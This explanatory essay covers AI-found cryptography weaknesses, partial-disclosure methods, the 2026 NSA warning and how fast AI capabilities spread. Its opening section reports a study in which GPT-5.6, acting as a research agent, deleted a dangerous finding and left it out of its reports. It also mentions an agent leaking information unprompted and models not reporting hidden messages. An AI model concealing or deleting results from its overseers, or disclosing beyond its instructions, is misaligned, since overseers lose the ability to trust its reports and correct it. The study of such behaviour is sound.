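Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what AI agents would put in a progress report in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, published on 13 November. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a finding no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation, could send no other message, and learned that these reports often leaked to the military.

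Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three routine ones from mathematics, biology or physics. Kezin and colleagues wrote eight main findings for each subject, five of which were dual-use, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. In one prompt, the model had supposedly found a fast way to break large numbers into their prime factors, which would defeat much of today's encryption. The researchers never stated in the prompts that a finding was dangerous, so the model had to recognise the danger and decide what to do.

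OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of the episodes, it deleted the result without reporting it. In one mathematics episode, the agent deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only ordinary findings. But another of its reports described the factoring result, explained the threat to encryption and recommended giving it the highest priority.

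OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always reported the deletion when they did. GPT-5.6 and Astra come from the same company, so an observer may not be able to predict much about a company's next model from the behavior of an earlier one.

If the 93 and 57 percent figures refer to the same episodes, in roughly a third of them GPT-5.6 left the finding out of its report but kept it in the files, where a supervisor could still find it. When the agent deleted a finding, the company might have only the logs of what the agent did.

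The scenario gave the models unusually strong reasons for silence. It told them about leaks to the military, which made an honest report look like a way of arming someone, and they had no private way to ask a supervisor. They also believed that no human would find the result again, so deleting it would hide it more or less permanently. Real findings are often easier to rediscover, as the races of 2026 showed, and an agent that deleted one might delay it by only a few weeks. The discoveries were also invented, and a model that suspected a test might have behaved differently with a real one. The 93 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents hide findings in ordinary research, but it does show that a widely available model will sometimes conceal a result from the people it works for without being told to.

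*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) gave models simulated office work in which the source material contained messages attributed to AI systems. Asking for reports in the instructions affected whether the models notified anyone, and in some cases a model interpreted a message correctly but did not mention it. The study covered messages, not scientific discoveries, but it suggests that a company should explicitly ask its agents to report anything dangerous they find.

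Agents may also disclose too much. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude leaked information, and coached a person into leaking, without being told to do either. One critic quoted in the article objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The same objection applies to the experiment by Kezin and colleagues, in which an agent told its employer too little. Still, the agents in both simulations departed from their instructions.

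A company that reads only its agents' reports would not know if an agent had deleted a proof. If it also keeps complete logs of the agents' work, it can compare the two and might recover the proof.

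## Announcing a result without the method: the cryptography findings of 2026

A company whose AI model has found a way to break widely used encryption can't safely publish the method, because attackers could use it before defenders replace the encryption. But if the company says nothing, defenders won't know to hurry, and a rival may publish first and take the credit. Scientists have used a compromise for more than four centuries, called partial disclosure, in which they announce the result without the method. In December 2026, two AI companies and the US government used partial disclosure to warn of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

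### Anagrams and sealed letters

In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope what looked like a smaller body on either side of Saturn. He did not want to publish yet, so he sent a string of 37 jumbled letters to Prague, where the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to decipher it. In November Galileo gave the solution, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet [Saturn] to be threefold." Anyone who had kept the letters could check that they spelled this sentence, which was evidence that he had made the discovery by the summer.

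Galileo's anagram was imperfect evidence because the same letters can spell other sentences. Kepler had rearranged them into a line of Latin about two moons of Mars. A less honest astronomer could have sent out random letters, waited for someone else's discovery and then rearranged the letters into a sentence that described it. Until Galileo explained his anagram, other astronomers knew only that he had something to announce.

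In 1676, Isaac Newton included an anagram in a letter meant for Leibniz to record that he had a version of calculus. The decoded text described the kind of problem Newton could solve but not how he solved it, so it proved little about his method when the two men's supporters later argued over who had invented calculus first.

A sealed letter fixes the wording as well as the date. The Academy of Sciences in Paris would register such a letter and keep it closed until the author asked to open it, so the author could not alter the text in the meantime. In November 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited one reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and the Academy opened it the following May. The Academy did not check whether a letter's contents were true, and nobody could read them while it was sealed, so outsiders got no warning of the findings.

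A sealed letter can also hide a finding for much longer than its author intended. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a paper on random processes. He died that June, and the Academy did not open the letter until 2000. By then Kiyosi Itô had independently developed much of the same theory. Until the letter was opened, Doeblin got no credit for being first, and nobody could build on the paper.

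### Hashes

A cryptographic hash serves the same purpose as a sealed letter but doesn't require an academy. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but no one knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same string. The researcher posts the string publicly to establish the date and releases the text later, so that others can recompute the string and check that it matches.

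A predictable text is easier to recover from its hash, because an outsider can guess the text and test each guess. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic had briefed a number of cryptographers on a forthcoming paper, and one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known about it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched, even though the title was 16 words long, a length that would once have seemed safe.

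Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all with a single guess at the title.

Even a well-made hash proves only that somebody had a text by a certain date. Hoskinson's would have shown that he knew the title, but not that he had made the discovery. A researcher who is unsure whether a conjecture is true can post hashes of two texts, one asserting it and one denying it, then reveal only the text that turns out to be right. A hash of a proof also doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

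### Zero-knowledge proofs

In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia 's rival in a public contest set him thirty problems involving cubic equations. Tartaglia solved them all, which convinced everyone that he had a general method, though he kept it secret. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea in 1985 when they introduced the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

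A standard example uses a map with 100 borders. The finder claims to know how to colour it with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove this without showing the colouring. The finder secretly swaps the colours at random (all the reds might become blue), covers every country and lets the checker choose one border. The finder then uncovers the two countries on either side. If they match, the claim is false.

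The finder swaps the colours again before each new round. An honest finder passes every round, and the checker sees only two different colours chosen at random, which reveals nothing about the rest of the map. A finder without a valid colouring must have at least one bad border, so the checker has at least a 1 percent chance of catching the cheat in each round. The chance of a cheat passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and more rounds make it as small as the checker likes.

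Cryptographers can adapt this to any claim whose proof a computer can check. They can also use a hash function to make the checker's choices, so the finder can publish a single proof that anyone can verify at any time.

| Device | What outsiders learn at once | What they can verify at once | What they can verify after the finder reveals the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | The finder has something to announce | Nothing | That the letters fit, though other sentences may fit too |
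| Sealed letter | At most, that a letter exists | The date of deposit | The exact text and its date |
| Hash | Someone has written something down | The date of posting | The exact text and its date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | What the finder claims | That the claim is true | The method |

Only the zero-knowledge proof gives an observer a reliable warning. The other devices establish who found the result first, but everyone else has to wait as long as the finder chooses.

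### Google's attack on elliptic curves

In spring 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. This cryptography secures much of the web and the signatures on bitcoin transactions. A user's private key is a secret number, which a computer combines with a fixed point on a curve to get a second point, the public key. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the best published method for reversing the calculation on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps for the usual 256-bit curves.

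A large quantum computer could do it much faster with Shor's algorithm, a method known since 1994. The size of the computer needed depends on how efficiently programmers can write the algorithm as a circuit, a sequence of basic quantum operations. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes how Google's researchers proved that they had a more efficient circuit without publishing it. According to the post, Aaronson considers this the first time anyone has announced a mathematical result this way.

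The proof has to cover a circuit that nobody outside Google has seen. One way to do this is for the researchers to publish a hash of the circuit and use the hash to choose a large number of test inputs. They then prove in zero knowledge that the hashed circuit gives the right answer on every test input and needs no more than a stated number of operations. They can't choose easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes the hash, which changes the tests.

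Such a proof does not establish when anyone will be able to run the attack, which depends on hardware. A separate Caltech paper, published at about the same time, described a cheaper way to correct errors in quantum computers. According to the blog post, the Caltech group estimated that breaking bitcoin signatures would take 25,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from estimates in the millions a year earlier. Google's Willow chip had 105 in late 2024. The blog post is a secondhand account and sometimes overstates the result. For example, it describes Google as already able to break the system, when Google had shown only that a future machine could do it with fewer resources.

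Defenders and attackers therefore learned which system was affected and could be confident that the claim was true. Learning that a smaller circuit was possible might also encourage attackers to look for it.

### November: rumours and a published attack

The events of late 2026 began with RSA, another widely used form of encryption, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Early in November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in systems using 1,024-bit RSA keys, a size that security engineers already regarded as out of date. Digg reported that one weakness lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk.

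In the last full week of November, Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had at least one "bombshell" relevant to code-breaking. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes how this became a rumour that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Aaronson qualified the rumour, and The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation of it as of 25 November.

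Some people traced the story to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, who pointed out that the papers did not contain a faster attack. They proved how long an existing factoring method takes, without the unproven assumptions used in earlier analyses.

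On 30 November Anthropic published its research on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the new post-quantum standards. Organisations are adopting these standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind the standards in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

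*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing it. The panel concluded that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

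Aaronson reacted more strongly that day. He wrote that if the result was correct, nobody could still consider the lattice problems hard for quantum computers, though he noted that the algorithm was apparently impractical. He and the panel were mostly answering different questions. A slow algorithm can undermine the theoretical case for a system many years before anyone can use it to read a message. Because Anthropic had published the method, other cryptographers could examine both questions for themselves.

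### December: a warning without details

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and named neither the companies nor the affected systems.

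Many readers connected this with Anthropic's papers of two days earlier. On 3 December, the British government said the two were separate. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

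On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

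| Date | Google DeepMind's RSA weaknesses | Anthropic's lattice attack | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unknown | Unknown | "Recent months", exact dates withheld |
| Confidential notice | Unknown | Before 30 November | Before 2 December |
| Announcement | Early November | 30 November | 2 December |
| Published method | Unknown | 30 November | Still unpublished on 6 December |
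| Spread | Unknown | Anyone can read the method, but nobody can run the attack in practice | Unknown |

Aaronson's November post may have been a leak of the undisclosed weaknesses, after they were discovered but before they were announced. It could instead have referred to the lattice work, or to both.

It is hard to date when knowledge of the undisclosed weaknesses spread, because Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses and it is unclear from the statement whether any were the same. If they found the same weakness, knowledge of it had spread as soon as the second company found it, before the public heard anything. The companies also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", so they evidently think others could find the weaknesses too, or already have.

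Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, raises another uncertainty about the discovery date by asking whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" is some evidence that the NSA did not already know, but his information came from the NSA. If the agency did know, the weaknesses may have been kept secret for years, and the AI companies were the second and third to find them.

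### Working out what the NSA left unsaid

The NSA did not name a broken algorithm in the guidance it issued on 2 December. Within hours, however, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains widely used encryption software, used the guidance to infer, in several steps, that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026).

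He first noted that the news came from AI companies and that the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. The NSA had also told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 in their systems. The other curves include P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that secure most web connections. The agency suggested P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as temporary replacements, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a serious attack on them. Finally, it accepted combining Curve25519 with a post-quantum algorithm, against its earlier advice, apparently because that was the quickest upgrade available.

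Matishak and Martin note two points against the inference: none of the listed algorithms has NSA approval for these systems anyway, and the guidance does not describe them as broken. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who argued that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack.

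In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) added on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. To them a system is broken if an attack needs noticeably fewer steps than the system's designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The table shows how much this difference in meaning matters for a 256-bit curve, assuming a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

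| Steps needed | Time to find one private key | Would a cryptographer call it broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 (the intended level) | About 11 trillion years | No |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years | Yes |
| 2^80 | About two weeks | Yes |

The official statements fit either of the last two rows. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That suggests a very expensive attack that a government could perhaps afford. It could become cheaper as people improve it.

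### What the warning achieved

The clearest benefit is that several organisations brought forward their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call on the day it came out. According to Soghoian, the US standards agency NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. int08h reports that Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, on 15 March 2027.

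These were still plans in the first week of December, and some of the acceleration had begun earlier. In March Google had brought its recommended deadline for the switch forward to 2029, a year earlier than most organisations were planning for. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their digital signatures. The British timetable did not change, though Whitehouse said its deadlines were not optional.

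How much switching sooner helps depends on what the cryptography protects. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Switching in 2027 instead of 2030 protects three more years of messages but does nothing for those already recorded. A forged signature, however, helps an attacker only while others still trust the old key, so organisations that retire their old keys before an attack becomes practical can avoid this harm entirely.

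### What it cost

People filled in the details that the notice left out. On the online forum LessWrong, *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026) took the notice as strong evidence that AI had found an efficient way to factor numbers or break elliptic curves, at least in theory. A commenter wondered whether a government was instead about to build a working quantum computer. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed to the agency a claim it had not made. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported that bitcoin was at a two-year low the day after the warning, though other things may have contributed to the fall.

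Outside experts also could not check the finding. On 3 December, NIST stated its confidence in the post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that it named no affected algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He understands that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Whitehouse's confirmation is some evidence for the finding, since the NCSC has its own experts, but he did not describe any independent test. The lattice attack, which was less urgent, received far more public scrutiny.

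This makes it hard for organisations to choose a temporary replacement. Valsorda thinks larger RSA keys might be adequate for now, and the NSA's guidance suggests them. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, confirmed that the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A company that can't yet install post-quantum signatures doesn't know whether switching from P-256 to RSA would make it safer.

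The warning probably also helped attackers a little. If Valsorda is right, anyone looking for the attack now knows to concentrate on 256-bit curves and ordinary computers. Some of this was hard to avoid, because defenders need to know which algorithms to replace first, and attackers can read the same advice.

### Should the companies disclose more?

Soghoian argues that secrecy encourages a rushed and expensive migration that could take important systems offline. People who knew which algorithms were affected, and how badly, could replace the most exposed systems first and test the others properly. He also thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such a weakness secret. The US government has a process for weighing secrecy against safety when it finds a security flaw, but he considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks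 on the mathematics of encryption.

Cryptographers also favour openness because a system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it, a reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave in their own statement. In the spring, Aaronson compared Google's result to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's 1940 calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need, which they did not publish. According to *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, the security experts he consulted disagreed with the comparison and told him that openness had usually helped defenders more than attackers.

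That experience comes largely from software flaws, which a supplier can often fix with a patch. Replacing an algorithm takes much longer, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one, and some equipment has encryption that can't be changed. If the companies published a practical attack, attackers could use it for years before the last vulnerable system was replaced. The companies also cite Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't follow that they should publish how to exploit them.

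The case for naming the affected algorithms is much stronger than the case for publishing the method. Speculation has already pointed attackers towards P-256, so if it is correct, they would learn little from official confirmation. If it is wrong, defenders are hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm. A rough estimate of how long an attack would take would also help, since an organisation should respond differently to an attack that takes 40,000 years than to one that takes two weeks.

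The companies could support such a statement without revealing the method. If the attack is practical to run, outside cryptographers could create new public keys and ask the companies for the matching private keys, much as Tartaglia's rival set him equations to solve. If the attack takes too much computation to run but the companies have a computer-checked proof that it works, they could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have it. Either approach would make attackers more confident that the attack works, so the companies might reasonably wait until the most important systems have switched to other cryptography.

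To address the missing dates, each company could immediately post a hash of its internal records of the discovery, with a random number added, and release the records once the old algorithms are out of use. The hash would stop anyone from rewriting the records undetected, though it would not prove when the discovery happened. Outsiders could then use the records to estimate how long the weaknesses had stayed hidden and how much time passed between the two companies' discoveries.

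## How quickly a capability reaches others

The time gained from the NSA's December warning runs out when somebody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can exploit the same weaknesses. They might find the weaknesses themselves, work them out from what the companies and agencies have said, hire someone who knows, or steal the method. They might also download an AI model that has the capability. Depending on the route, the capability can take from a few days to more than a decade to spread.

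### Making the same discovery twice

Sociologists call a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple". *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) recounts that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264. Two people or teams had made the discovery in 179 of these cases, three in 51, and more than three in 34.

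About 20 percent of these multiples fell within a single year and another 18 percent within two years, but 34 percent were at least ten years apart. Some of the long gaps arose because the later discoverer could not have known about the earlier work. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other scientists rediscovered them.

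Lists of multiples can't directly show how likely rediscovery is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Merton adds that historians seldom know how many others worked on a problem and failed. The ratio of triples to doubles still allows a rough estimate. Suppose the number of people who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare, independent events. If the average is m, discoveries made by three people are m/3 times as common as those made by two. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles give an m of about 0.85. About 37 percent of the discoveries that anyone made would then have been made more than once.

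That figure is probably too high, since a discovery with three claimants is more likely to get into a history book than one with two. It also doesn't measure speed. Near-ties in the Protein Data Bank involved only about 5 percent of projects.

Two cases of secret research in cryptography have reliable dates. In January 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method, now called RSA, at MIT in April 1977, 41 months after Cocks. GCHQ said nothing publicly about its work until 1997.

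By 1974, IBM researchers designing the encryption standard DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes to a message alter the encrypted text. They kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that his team had already known about it in 1974. Few people outside government and IBM were studying ciphers in the 1970s, which probably helps explain the 16-year lead.

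### The chance of still being alone

A simple formula shows how the number of rivals affects such a lead. With one rival who makes the finding at a rate of q a month, the chance of still being alone after T months is exp(−qT), as in the race for priority. With n such rivals working independently, it is exp(−qT) multiplied by itself n times:

exp(−nqT)

With four rivals (n = 4) and q = 0.05, the finding has an 82 percent chance of still being exclusive after one month and a 30 percent chance after six. The average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(nq), or five months. On these figures, if a company kept a finding hidden for six months before announcing it, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one rival also had it by then.

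Merton's intervals suggest that no single rate fits all discoveries. He found that 38 percent of rediscoveries came within two years and 34 percent came ten or more years apart. A constant rate that matched the first figure would put only 9 percent ten or more years apart. Some discoveries seem to be within reach of many people at once, while others go a long time before anyone finds them again.

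### How often people find the same software flaw

Security researchers have measured rediscovery more directly, because they need to know whether others will find a flaw they are keeping secret. Someone who reports a flaw in confidence commonly waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the software's maintainers can fix it. This embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

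A 2017 RAND Corporation study estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held flaws each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the rate at 15 to 20 percent for a different set of flaws. At RAND's rate, a flaw would have about a 1.5 percent chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo.

In 2026, with many people using AI to search the same programs, maintainers reported that different people were often finding the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, but duplicates now arrived every day, which he said had never happened before. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's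 *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find bugs discovered with AI simultaneously, "often on the same day".

The best number so far comes from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once, but he did not say over what period. If the duplicates all arrived within 90 days, the combined rate, nq, would be about 0.135 a month, nearly 30 times RAND's.

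| Source of the rate | Combined rate (nq) a month | Exclusive after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2017 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 97% | 94% |
| Samba, 2026, if duplicates came within 90 days | 0.135 | 87% | 44% | 20% |
| Four rivals at 0.05 each | 0.2 | 82% | 30% | 9% |

The first two rows aren't strictly comparable. RAND studied flaws that someone was keeping for use in attacks, which may be harder to find than the ones people report, and Bagnall's figure of one third is one developer's impression. ROI AI, a company that uses AI to find bugs, replied on the same mailing list that it had seen little evidence of duplicates (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). But it had reported only about a dozen bugs to the project it mentioned, and it has an interest in its reports being original. The kernel maintainers see far more reports than any one finder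 does.

The Linux kernel's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues more generally that embargoes matter much less when attackers can use their own model to find the same flaw.

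### When rivals use the same tools

The formula assumes that teams succeed independently of one another. That was more plausible when the rivals were people with different training and hunches. AI companies train similar models on similar data, try them on the same famous problems, and upgrade them every few months. As a result, a problem that none of their models can solve in the spring may be solvable by all of them by autumn.

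Suppose current models can reach half of all possible findings. Each of four rivals makes each reachable finding at a rate of 0.1 a month and never makes the others, so the average rate is still 0.05. But a team that has just made a finding with a current model knows that the finding was reachable, so its rivals are likely to make it sooner than the average rate implies. The right formula for that team is exp(−0.4T), which puts its chance of being alone at 67 percent after one month and 9 percent after six. The average rate would give 82 and 30 percent.

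Tests on software flaws suggest that two people working independently with the same model on the same program would often find the same real flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each of several model configurations five times on the same code. Of the flaws that both a configuration and Snyk's own scanner found, 85 percent turned up in all five of the configuration's runs. These flaws may have been easy to find, since an ordinary scanner also caught them. Only 14 percent of the models' other reports turned up in every run, and many of those may have been false alarms.

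*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether less advanced models could find flaws that another AI system had already discovered. Four passes with one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than a single pass. Splitting the same number of passes among several models found even more, because each model missed different flaws. An attacker who runs a few models repeatedly could therefore rediscover many more flaws than a single test would suggest.

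A model well ahead of the others can also find things they can't find reliably. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave public models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1. GPT-5.5 still found three of the six bugs at least once, and its 18 attempts cost about $61 in total. Anthropic had a real lead on those bugs, but anyone willing to pay for a few hundred more attempts could probably have reduced it.

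The 3-SAT results are the clearest sign of dependence in research. Computer scientists had worked on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for about 25 years without refuting it, and then two companies refuted it at nearly the same time. With a single independent rival and a q of 0.05, the chance of a rediscovery within the ten days between Anthropic's discovery and OpenAI's announcement would be less than 2 percent. OpenAI has not said when it found its proof, so the real interval between the discoveries could be longer, and people notice coincidences more than they notice their absence. But a month later, the same two companies proved within hours of each other that VP and VNP are different. It is much more plausible that their models had recently become good enough than that two independent searches happened to end together twice.

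An observer who hears that one leading company has a new capability should therefore assume that another may have it already, especially if it came from applying a general-purpose model to a well-known problem. A capability that depended on unusual data or a private experiment is more likely to stay exclusive.

### Copying what is public

Rivals can also wait for a disclosure and copy it. Even a security fix can reveal a method, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a report on its *Open-weight models* page that describes an October 2026 test of this on the web browser Firefox. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. So far, this ability doesn't seem to have made real attacks much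 faster. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026.

Access to a model can be enough to copy its capabilities, even when its maker publishes no method. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges from thousands of accounts.

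The usual measure of how quickly a capability reaches others is the lag between leading closed models, which people can use only through their makers, and open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from an open-weight model's release to the first day a public closed model matched its score on a general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry, for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

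| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo (best American one) | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are public | 4–6 months |
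| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are private | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is how old the closed model's score that Kimi matches was on 3 December. The 64-day lag is the better guide to warning time because it ends when the weights became available.

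The difference between public and private tests suggests that some developers of open-weight models train on the public questions, or on something close to them. An observer who follows public leaderboards may therefore think a capability has spread a few months before it has. For hacking, which is closer to what most observers worry about, the lag of open-weight models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, and warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

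All these lags are measured from the day the public could first use the closed model. If a company used its model internally for three months before launch, and an open-weight model matched it 64 days after launch, the capability took about five months to spread, but someone relying on public announcements had only about two months' warning.

Another closed company often matches a capability before these lags end, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after Anthropic restricted Mythos. That company can still monitor its users and ban some of them, which nobody can do once the weights are public. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within about a year.

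### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of one company following another began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning and did not publish the training method. But it said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and that accuracy improved both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning.

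| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 in its chatbot | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba releases the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and method | 130 |
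| 24 January 2025 | Researchers at Berkeley reproduce the effect in a small model | 134 |

DeepSeek's method was simple. It gave a model problems with answers that a program could check, let it write reasoning of any length before answering, and rewarded correct answers. The model learned to check its own work and try other approaches without anyone showing it how. Four days after DeepSeek explained the method, the Berkeley team got a small version of this behaviour on a number puzzle for less than $30. They did not reproduce all of R1, but they got started within days of seeing the method, while rivals who had only o1's results and a few hints needed months.

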